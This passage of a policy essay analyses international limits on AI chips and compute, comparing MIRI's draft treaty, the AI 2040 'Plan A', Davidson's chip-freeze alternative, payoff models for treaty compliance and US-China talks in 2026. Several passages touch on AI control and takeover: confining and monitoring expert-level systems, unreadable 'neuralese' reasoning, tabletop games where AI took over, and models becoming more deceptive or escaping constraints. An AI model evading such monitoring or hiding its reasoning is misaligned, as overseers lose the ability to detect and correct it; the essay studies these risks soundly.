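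Quotas have a bigger role in this proposal than in MIRI's draft. Chip-producing countries would agree on how many high-performance chips to make, divide the total among their manufacturers and adjust it as risks changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled substances and with how oil-exporting countries coordinate their output. The oil comparison raises some doubt about compliance, because those countries often produce more than they agreed to.

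A quota would have to count computing power instead of chips. If each year's chips were 1.5 times as powerful as the previous year's, a factory that made the same number of chips every year would add 7.6 times as much computing power in year five as in year zero. MIRI's ban on chip research would prevent this, but the pause button includes no such ban.

The pause button also does not restrict algorithm research. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that better algorithms would soon make any fixed FLOP limit outdated. They suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, using broad tests of ability. When a model matched an earlier one with less compute, the panel would lower the limit. Regulators would need the power to revise the limit quickly, as the European Commission has under the EU's AI Act.

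### How better algorithms erode a FLOP limit

Suppose a certain ability takes C₀ operations to train when an agreement begins, and algorithms then improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same ability takes:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If progress divides the requirement by g each year, the requirement falls tenfold in 1 / log₁₀(g) years. That is about two years and one month at threefold progress a year, the rate that MIRI uses, and about 15 months at sixfold, Epoch AI's more recent estimate.

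The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train at the start. It also shows how many H100s could train a model of the same ability in two years.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed at 3× a year | H100s | FLOP needed at 6× a year | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.4 |
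| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.01 |

At sixfold progress, a run that the agreement bans at the start would need no approval after three years, unless somebody lowered the limits. Lowering them would work for a while, but after three years at either rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to be less than one H100. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. This is their main argument for restricting research, which they would otherwise prefer to leave free.

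Better algorithms could weaken a limit on chips by reducing the compute AI needs, and this progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of average progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need, and limits on chips would then no longer offer much protection.

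MIRI's draft schedules a review conference every three years, which would be much too slow on its own. If progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 between conferences, or 216 if the yearly factor is six. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

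A cap on chips would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If the world's computing power stayed constant while algorithms improved threefold a year, effective compute would still grow ninefold in two years. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly if the supply of chips were fixed, and one purpose of the AI Futures Model is to estimate how much more slowly.

### What happens when compute stops growing

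The AI Futures Model is a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define as AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the group's December 2025 announcement, defines this as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is less demanding than DeepMind's definition.

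One set of runs used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and stopped the growth of both training and experimental compute on a chosen date. The companies kept the chips they already had.

| Compute growth stops | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

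Stopping in 2027 makes the wait for the automated coder about four times as long. Stopping in 2029 adds only about a year to the wait, though it still triples the time from the automated coder to superintelligence.

The fourfold delay has two causes. About half of AI progress comes from larger amounts of training compute, and that half stops immediately. The other half comes from better algorithms, which slow down gradually as researchers go without the extra experiments they would have run. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Experimental compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the model expects this to slow to about twofold by 2030. Those rates raise research productivity each year by a factor of:

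2.5^log₁₀(3) ≈ 1.55 at threefold growth

2.5^log₁₀(2) ≈ 1.32 at twofold growth

Growth in the human workforce adds much less, a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2 a year. Compute therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort.

Removing that 70% has no effect on the first day, because the researchers still have all their chips. But the gap between the experiments they can run and those they would have run widens every year. Over the first 12 years, algorithms improve at about half their normal pace on average. With training compute frozen as well, overall progress runs at about half of a half, or a quarter, of its normal speed.

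The effect of a halt depends heavily on its timing. In 2029, the automated coder is little more than a year away. Companies have already bought most of the chips they need to build it, and algorithm research has had no time to slow. They also keep their experimental compute, which is several times what they had at the start of 2027. Progress after the automated coder slows by a larger factor because there is more left to make and the shortage has more time to take effect. The delay might be greater still in reality, because the model leaves out AI that improves hardware, and a halt would stop that too.

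The dates are much less reliable than the pattern. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in the simpler model. Changing just one of the 33, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

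The baseline has also moved since those runs. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. METR then estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

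They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which the group sketches in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

If they are right, the nine-year delay is no longer possible. A halt at the start of 2027 would come less than a year before the milestone, so it would resemble the 2029 halt in the older runs and might delay the milestone by only a few months. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ. Still, a halt could give governments extra years if it slowed the stages after that milestone threefold or fourfold.

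### Whether existing chips already suffice

Some people doubt that stopping chip production would help much. They think the world already has enough chips for AI far beyond human ability and lacks only a better algorithm. One such estimate is that even ending processor production worldwide would make the remaining wait only 1.3 to 3 times as long. This is fairly close to the AI Futures Model, in which a halt makes the wait for the automated coder between just under two and four times as long.

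A cap on new chips would not stop developers from training more models like those of 2026, because existing chips are enough. According to Kaplan, most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform that many in 12 days, on the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for 16 H100s.

Existing chips may not be enough to find the better algorithm. If somebody had an algorithm for superintelligence, ten years of study might well produce a version that fits in one data centre. Discovering the algorithm with only one data centre is harder, because researchers learn a lot from training larger models and watching how they behave. Limiting new chips would slow that discovery but not prevent it.

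Even if a ceiling kept each system mildly superhuman, existing chips could run AI that designs better chips. A limit introduced during the plateau would therefore have to govern the use of existing chips from the first day. MIRI's draft includes such rules, since it lets inspectors have chips switched off. The pause button's renewable licences could also switch chips off remotely once the technology was secure enough.

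## Whether to hold back chips or software

Governments that want to keep AI on a plateau can hold back chips, software or both. The MIRI draft agreement would ban most research on algorithms and could also cap chip production. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, proposes holding back mainly software while the world's computing power grows about 10,000-fold in ten years. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks so many chips would make the end of the plateau far more dangerous, and he leans towards freezing chips first.

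### The plateau in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation and not a prediction. In its story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describe the main stages:

| Year | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Most other countries join. |
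| 2030 | Research resumes in public view. |
| 2030–2035 | Companies train better AI, mainly by using more compute. Both governments raise the permitted level of ability together. |
| 2035 | AI equals or beats the top human experts in every field, and governments stop raising the limit. |
| 2035–2040 | AI systems help people work out how to make more capable AI safe. |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and careful progress towards superintelligence resumes. |

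The pause in 2035 would be close to the mildly superhuman plateau, but policy would keep AI at that level. The pause would limit how capable each system is but not how many there are. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's world has the computing power of 60 billion H100s by 2034, about 200 times what his figures imply for 2029. With that much computing power running many expert-level systems together, AI as a whole might already outperform any human organisation.

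To slow software progress, companies have to publish almost everything about how they train AI, though customers' conversations stay private. The Consortium, an international body, decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. Publication also makes research less profitable, because rivals can copy each discovery. However, the online discussion of *AI 2040* quotes Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's six authors, as conceding that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Some algorithmic progress continues anyway, which the AI Futures Project accepts because research on making AI safe is bound to improve AI a little as a side effect.

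During the pause, safety depends mostly on confinement. Companies keep the systems in guarded data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor the systems. Alexander expects this to work for systems at the level of top human experts, but not for a superintelligence.

The scenario may start too late. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal begins.

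### Why let chips multiply?

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he prefers hardware growth partly because people can read how today's models reason. A model writes out its steps in words before it answers, and this "chain of thought" may reveal that it is planning something its developers would not want. A more efficient design might reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read, called neuralese. If chips are plentiful, developers can make AI more capable by building larger models that still reason in words. This helps only as long as the words reflect what the model is doing.

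Safer methods might also use more compute. Kokotajlo gives the example of a method that works well but needs ten times as much. If the world's computing power grows fivefold a year, as it does in the scenario's early years, developers can meet that need in about 17 months. With a fixed stock of chips, they have to run a tenth as much AI or wait ten times as long for each result.

He also suspects that most of the danger comes from changes in kind. A larger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier than the original, but a new way of learning might break the techniques that kept earlier models under control. Governments also can't make people forget an algorithm, though they can destroy a data centre.

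### A year of progress in two weeks

Davidson's critique, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the chips to dry wood. A city stops a fire at its gates, then builds large wooden structures to study and guide it. If the fire gets in after all, it spreads much faster than it would have without them.

The figures come from the AI Futures Project. Computing power grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes it 126 times as large. It then grows by another 0.7 factors of ten in one year and by about 0.2 a year for six years, which multiplies it by a further 79. Davidson rounds both numbers to 100. Each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so:

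speed-up = 5^log₁₀(growth in compute)

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of a one-year explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The last row is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 factors of ten a year for the later growth, so the explosion could take between 5 and 37 hours. The factor of five matters even more. Five is plausible here because the extra chips would also run more AI researchers, but the AI Futures Model's factor for experimental compute is only 2.5. With that factor, the explosion would take about two months in 2033 and nine days in 2040.

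A reader of the version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objects that extra chips cannot shorten the wait for an experiment's results. Suppose that a share s of the original year consists of such waiting:

length in years = s + (1 − s) / speed-up

If s is 5%, the explosion takes 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. An explosion lasting less than a day would require almost no waiting, which is hard to believe. But even a few weeks would give governments very little time to react. Kokotajlo's rough guess is similar, as he thinks a year's progress might take only a month by 2033.

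Plan A would store up algorithms as well as chips. Companies would keep discovering algorithms that the Consortium forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to start an explosion would also grow during the 2030s, and each would have to worry that another might start one first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But suppose the software feedback loop would have stalled for lack of chips, and the risk of extinction was only 10%. Plan A would supply the missing chips, and the end of the deal could set off an explosion that would otherwise never have happened.

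### Have other technologies had an overhang?

Davidson's argument is a version of the hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate while AI is held back and then allow a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, looked for overhangs in other fields and found almost none. This suggests that progress after a pause normally resumes from about where it stopped.

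An overhang requires an unusual set of conditions: some input must accumulate during the pause, a shortage of that input must have been limiting progress, and people must be able to use it quickly afterwards. A ten-year ban on faster aircraft would not produce a stockpile of faster engines, because engineers would have little reason to build them and could learn nothing from flying them. If few technologies have met these conditions, the lack of historical cases is weak evidence about one that does.

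People who expect an overhang in AI reply that compute may be AI's main bottleneck. Companies can also use chips to run existing models during a pause, so the stock of chips can keep growing even if nobody trains new models. Under Plan A the stock would certainly grow, since governments would permit it. The evidence on the bottleneck is mixed. Kaplan credits most recent gains to better algorithms, but companies found those algorithms while their compute was growing quickly. A large overhang is therefore still plausible, and the historical record gives more reason to doubt Davidson's exact numbers than his general point.

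A software pause would delay AI even if compute kept growing and created an overhang. Suppose governments freeze software for three years while compute grows a hundredfold. When the freeze ends, companies can train with 100 times as much effective compute as before. If software had kept improving threefold a year, it would have added another factor of 27, for a total of 2,700. The danger is that AI would advance too quickly after the freeze for anyone to correct mistakes.

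### Mutually assured compute destruction

To deal with the overhang, the AI Futures Project proposes that if the deal collapses, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began. To make this possible, new chips could require regular codes from the rival government to keep working. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's data centres without attacking its rival's home territory. A missile strike on data centres near Washington could easily start a world war, and Kokotajlo hopes that an attack in a third country would be less likely to do so.

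The countries would keep chips equal to what they had before the deal in protected storage. If everything went as planned, a collapse of the deal would return them to roughly where they started. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls the idea a version of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), an earlier proposal in which countries deter a rival's bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it.

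Davidson doubts that governments could act in time. They would have to notice a violation, agree on what it meant and destroy the chips before the explosion was over. Kokotajlo expects fast detection because research data centres would publish records of their activity in real time, for rival companies and governments to read. This would be much better than monthly inspections. But a government that meant to cheat could prepare in advance, possibly with the help of millions of expert-level AIs. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for weaknesses in the verification system.

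His greatest worry is that governments could carry out the threat but would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that an attack would bring retaliation. With compute destruction, fear of retaliation would also protect a country that broke the deal. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead the United States to destroy China's.

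China would also lose ground to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, more than half as much. But the United States has 80% of the protected chips and China has 8%. If both sides destroyed all the other chips, China would be left with a tenth as much compute as the United States.

A country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace destroyed data centres, so Plan A puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival can also destroy. By the late 2030s, those zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of a country's industry.

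Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous, but thinks it should be, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's chips over a tariff. He wants them to destroy chips only to prevent something they fear more than that cost. If a rival's project did not frighten them that much, they would use ordinary diplomacy, and the project would probably be less dangerous. Even if they misjudged it, the world would have had several more years to prepare than without a deal.

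This reply works best when the danger is obvious. Kokotajlo says his biggest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and in that case nobody would see a reason to destroy anything. A government that thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, but was certain that acting would ruin the economy, could also easily hesitate for a few days, which might be too long.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but the world could then lose most of its industry to one false alarm. The threat also gets harder to organise if a third power such as Europe catches up. Some European data centres would have to be within China's reach and others within America's, so the United States would have to rely on China to punish a European violation.

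### Freezing chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, companies could start building again, but new factories and data centres take years, so an explosion would begin with about as many chips as the world had when the freeze started. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable plan and says he would be very happy with it.

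People in the discussion of *AI 2040* propose two other ways to limit hardware.

| Plan | Chips | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | Multiply, but rivals can destroy the new ones | Regulators hold back dangerous algorithms |
| Davidson's alternative | Stop multiplying | Advances slowly, with pauses when needed |
| Plan A* | Governments tightly limit supply | Advances freely, but more slowly for lack of chips |
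| Dismantling the industry | Governments destroy factories and many existing chips | Leading research stops |

Plan A* comes from a commenter at Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the *AI 2040* project. It would keep much of Plan A but slow AI by limiting the supply of chips, without trying to stop research on algorithms. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

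Freezing the number of chips would probably gain less than 15 years. The AI Futures Model runs imply that a halt in 2029 would delay superintelligence by about four years, and one in 2027 by at least 12. To gain 15 to 30 years, governments would probably have to reduce the stock of chips as well as stop adding to it.

Another commenter would destroy chip factories, the machines that print advanced chips, and a large share of existing AI chips. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and retraining leading models would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate a new deal.

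The same commenter explains why Plan A's limits on software might fail. Suppose an Indian company publishes a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but standard tests don't show it. American officials are busy with complaints about biased models and about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Later tests suggest that it may make models more deceptive, and the president has to ask other leaders to give it up. Officials have much more practice at controlling factories and machines than software, and the commenter doubts that such a process could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

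### Which plan is safer while it lasts?

If a deal holds, Plan A is probably safer than a freeze on chips. Developers could keep using large models that reason in words and could use inefficient safety methods. A freeze would put them under more pressure to adopt neuralese or another efficient design that people understand less well.

Davidson accepts this cost but thinks Plan A only postpones the problem, because somebody will eventually have to make neuralese safe unless governments ban it forever. Very capable AI whose reasoning people can still read would help with that work under Plan A, while his alternative would rely on less capable AI but leave the world with fewer chips and make it easier to stop if something went wrong.

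A reader of the critique on Forethought's newsletter replies that software is much less predictable. Larger models have tended to improve fairly smoothly, but nobody knows what would follow from a design that kept learning after training and needed far less data. The reader also expects the American and Chinese governments to argue endlessly about which research to allow. This second objection also applies to Plan A, because the Consortium has to rule on algorithms. Plan A* avoids these arguments by not restricting research, but that means it can't block a dangerous discovery.

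Overly crude limits on chips can also slow safety research. The AI Futures Project has played about ten tabletop games that start from a deal like Plan A. In one, the players kept cutting the compute available for AI but could not see how companies used the rest. After several years they had learned little about how to make AI safe, partly because few people could work with the systems. A new government then removed the limits, and AI advanced quickly and took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening about twice. The games show how such a plan could fail but not how likely that is, since the players and organisers decide what happens.

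### Secret projects

Any plan has to allow for chips that inspectors never find. Alexander puts these at about 1.5% of the stock when the deal begins, and reports an estimate that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to start an intelligence explosion. The open projects would begin with about 66 times as much compute as the secret one. Under Plan A, that lead would grow to about 660,000 times by 2040 if the secret project gained no new chips, whereas it would stay at 66 times if governments froze the stock.

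Leaks make the difference larger. When AI improves mainly through new algorithms, each one that leaks helps the secret project, but the project can't copy a thousand new data centres. Davidson suggests better security and a preference for algorithms that work well only at very large scale. Companies could also design software and chips together, so that the best software would run badly on anyone else's hardware. These measures might help, but they would have to work for many years against governments that are good at spying.

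Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest AI companies could do it in months with the chips they already have. He concludes that anyone who fears the secret project should be even more afraid of having no deal.

Plentiful chips do make a secret project more dangerous, because any more capable AI it built could achieve far more in a world full of data centres and robots than in one with few of either. The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry also notes that most chips wear out after about five years, so a secret project would struggle if nobody was making replacements.

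### Changing course

Davidson argues for beginning with software because governments could reverse a freeze on chips more easily than Plan A. We do not yet know whether they could detect violations quickly, could find every secret project or would be willing to destroy data centres. Governments that freeze chips can start building data centres again if they later learn that new software is too hard to control. If they begin with Plan A and the threat to destroy data centres doesn't work, they have to persuade companies and voters to give up a huge part of the economy.

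But software progress is also irreversible. A government that switched from advancing software to adding chips after five years would still have five years of new algorithms, and each added chip would be more dangerous than it would have been at the start. If the government returned to large, simple models, it could not be sure that nobody used the newer methods.

Governments that still trusted each other enough to cooperate could eliminate chips without an attack by stopping production and letting the existing ones wear out over about five years. That would be expensive and far too slow in a crisis, but easier to accept than bombing. Plan A is therefore easier to reverse than Davidson suggests if governments change their minds together, but not if one of them breaks the deal.

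Most of Plan A's safety benefits also don't require 10,000 times as many chips. If governments let computing power grow only tenfold by 2040, developers could use a safety method that needed ten times as much compute. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about ten weeks after tenfold growth, compared with 14 hours after 10,000-fold growth.

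## Whether governments would agree and keep to it

A limit on chips would work only if rival governments agreed to it and kept to it for years. A plateau would give them time to negotiate and set up inspections. It would also make AI less frightening and chips more profitable, which would weaken the case for a limit. As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to keep talking about AI risks, but not to limit chips or computing power.

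### The choice facing two rivals

Suppose that two rival countries each either limit their chips or keep building. Extra chips are worth V to a country that builds them. If only one country builds, it also gains an advantage A, and its rival loses the same amount. D is the harm each country expects from a hardware takeoff, calculated as the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Assume that the takeoff happens even if only one country builds, and that both countries then suffer the harm.

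| | China limits | China builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US limits** | Both get 0 | US gets −A − D, China gets V + A − D |
| **US builds** | US gets V + A − D, China gets −A − D | Both get V − D |

The outcome depends on how large D is. The next table uses V = 3 and A = 4.

| D | Both limit | Both build | One breaks the deal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 each | 1 each | Breaker 5, other −6 | Neither country wants a limit |
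| 5 | 0 each | −2 each | Breaker 2, other −9 | Both prefer a limit, but each gains by breaking it |
| 10 | 0 each | −7 each | Breaker −3, other −14 | Neither gains by breaking the limit |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever D lies between V and V + A. Above V + A, mutual restraint is stable, but only between countries that trust each other. At D = 10, a country that expects its rival to build should build too, because −7 is better than −14. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

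p > (V + A) / D

In this example, each country has to be more than 70% confident in the other.

Inspections can make a deal hold in the middle row. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a country cheating before it gains any advantage. If they do, its rival starts building too, and the cheating country ends up with −2 instead of 2. On average, cheating brings 2 − 4q, which is a loss if inspectors catch more than half of all violations in time. Inspections don't help in the top row, where both countries would rather build.

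The United States and China are less alike than the rivals in these tables. The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so a freeze at current levels would make China's second place permanent. China would probably demand a larger quota or some other compensation.

### What a plateau would change

A plateau would help most with inspections. Reliable checks built into chips are still years away, and governments racing towards superintelligence might not have that long. Mildly superhuman AI could speed up inspection efforts by searching satellite images and power records for hidden sites, or by proving that inspection software does what its designers intended. But it could also help a government that wanted to cheat design a factory that looks like something else, and governments wouldn't trust each other's AI to do the checking.

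The history of nuclear testing suggests that rivals agree most easily on what they can verify. In early 1963, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly over how many on-site inspections a complete test ban should allow each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow offered at most three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance, and went on testing underground. Large chip factories are also hard to hide, but research on algorithms, like underground testing, is harder to detect.

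A plateau would make each chip more valuable. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If a single H100 could run a system that did the work of an expert paid $100 an hour, it would do $876,000 worth of work in a year of running nonstop. Competition would soon push down the price of that work, but a cap on chips would slow the fall by keeping chips scarce. Someone could therefore earn more from a smuggled chip if the cap worked well.

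A plateau could make governments more or less likely to make an agreement and keep to it. If the plateau is real, building more chips than a rival does not lead to superintelligence, so a government has less to gain from cheating. But a country with more AI workers and robots could still outproduce its rival, including in weapons.

The expected harm, D, would probably seem smaller every year. Under Lindy's law, a plateau that has lasted one year has a 50% chance of ending within the next year, while one that has lasted ten years has a 9% chance. But if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, there would be about 9,500 times as much of it after ten years, so a restart could be much more sudden even though governments would worry about it less.

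If policy caused the plateau, its success would weaken support for it. Voters who had seen ten quiet years might conclude that the danger was never real, just as people sometimes stop vaccinating their children once a disease has become rare. The best time to agree on a limit is probably early in a plateau, while people still remember why they were alarmed and there are relatively few chips.

The AI Futures Project knows that its Plan A would be hard to sell even now. Axios' *First look* mentions a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying it is still worth recommending what would be good. A columnist at Semafor thinks the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about leaders who set aside self-interest, and suggests that promising prosperity might persuade people better than fear. That promise could help win support for a pause in software, but it is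 a poor argument for limiting chips because, according to the same column, realising the benefits of today's AI will require more data centres.

### Where diplomacy stands

When Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Before the meeting, *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little agreement, and *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (Palmer, 2026) argued that the two had fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it.

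*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what the two governments would tell each other. The governments may not agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.

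Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two sides discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

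The most specific result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the promise would work.

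Trump's position is unclear. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he publicly rejected guardrails in September while American officials discussed them with China. According to *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (Bloomberg, November 2026), he told foreign leaders on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That would include a verified cap on chips.

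Chinese official language about AI has become more alarmed. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay is evidence that some people in the party think D in the payoff tables is large, but it does not commit China to anything.

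Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails he proposed. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good.

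Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham would like this agreement to come before a British AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, predicts that American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies will be hard to reconcile.

None of these agreements or proposals limits chips or compute, but the dialogue and the incident channel could help build the trust that restraint requires. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that each country needs to see enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse to race. She also wants the talks kept separate from economic competition. So far they have not been, since the Shenzhen summit also covered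 about $60 billion in tariff cuts.

### Chip controls aimed at a rival

The United States restricts access to compute, but mainly to hold back China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of this computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will also need a licence, because American officials see a higher than normal risk of the chips ending up in China. Beijing condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures.

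The rule does not change the world's total supply of chips, because American companies can buy whatever Chinese companies cannot use. It also supports a suspicion Thorbecke describes, that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China's technology. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster raised this suspicion before the September summit. But enforcing the rule might help a future treaty, because officials will have to learn who is renting large amounts of computing power, and treaty inspectors would need the same information.

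The history of these controls is a bad sign for a limit meant to last decades. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped most countries' imports of advanced chips but exempted 18 close partners. The Trump administration soon announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). In December 2025, Trump also approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. American policy therefore loosened and then partly tightened again in less than two years. Washington has poorly enforced a limit meant to hold back a rival, and it may do worse with one that also binds American companies.

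Allies also disagree about the details of export controls. In early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service chipmaking machines already installed in Chinese factories, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The companies argued that if they had to leave, Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work. By then Washington had accepted that its controls would push China to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, a future agreement will require inspecting more factories, with fewer bottlenecks to rely on.

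Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and compute, but considers a middle path more likely. That path could be the worst of the three for a mutual limit, because it would give China a reason to distrust the United States without reliably holding back Chinese computing power.

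### Pressure at home

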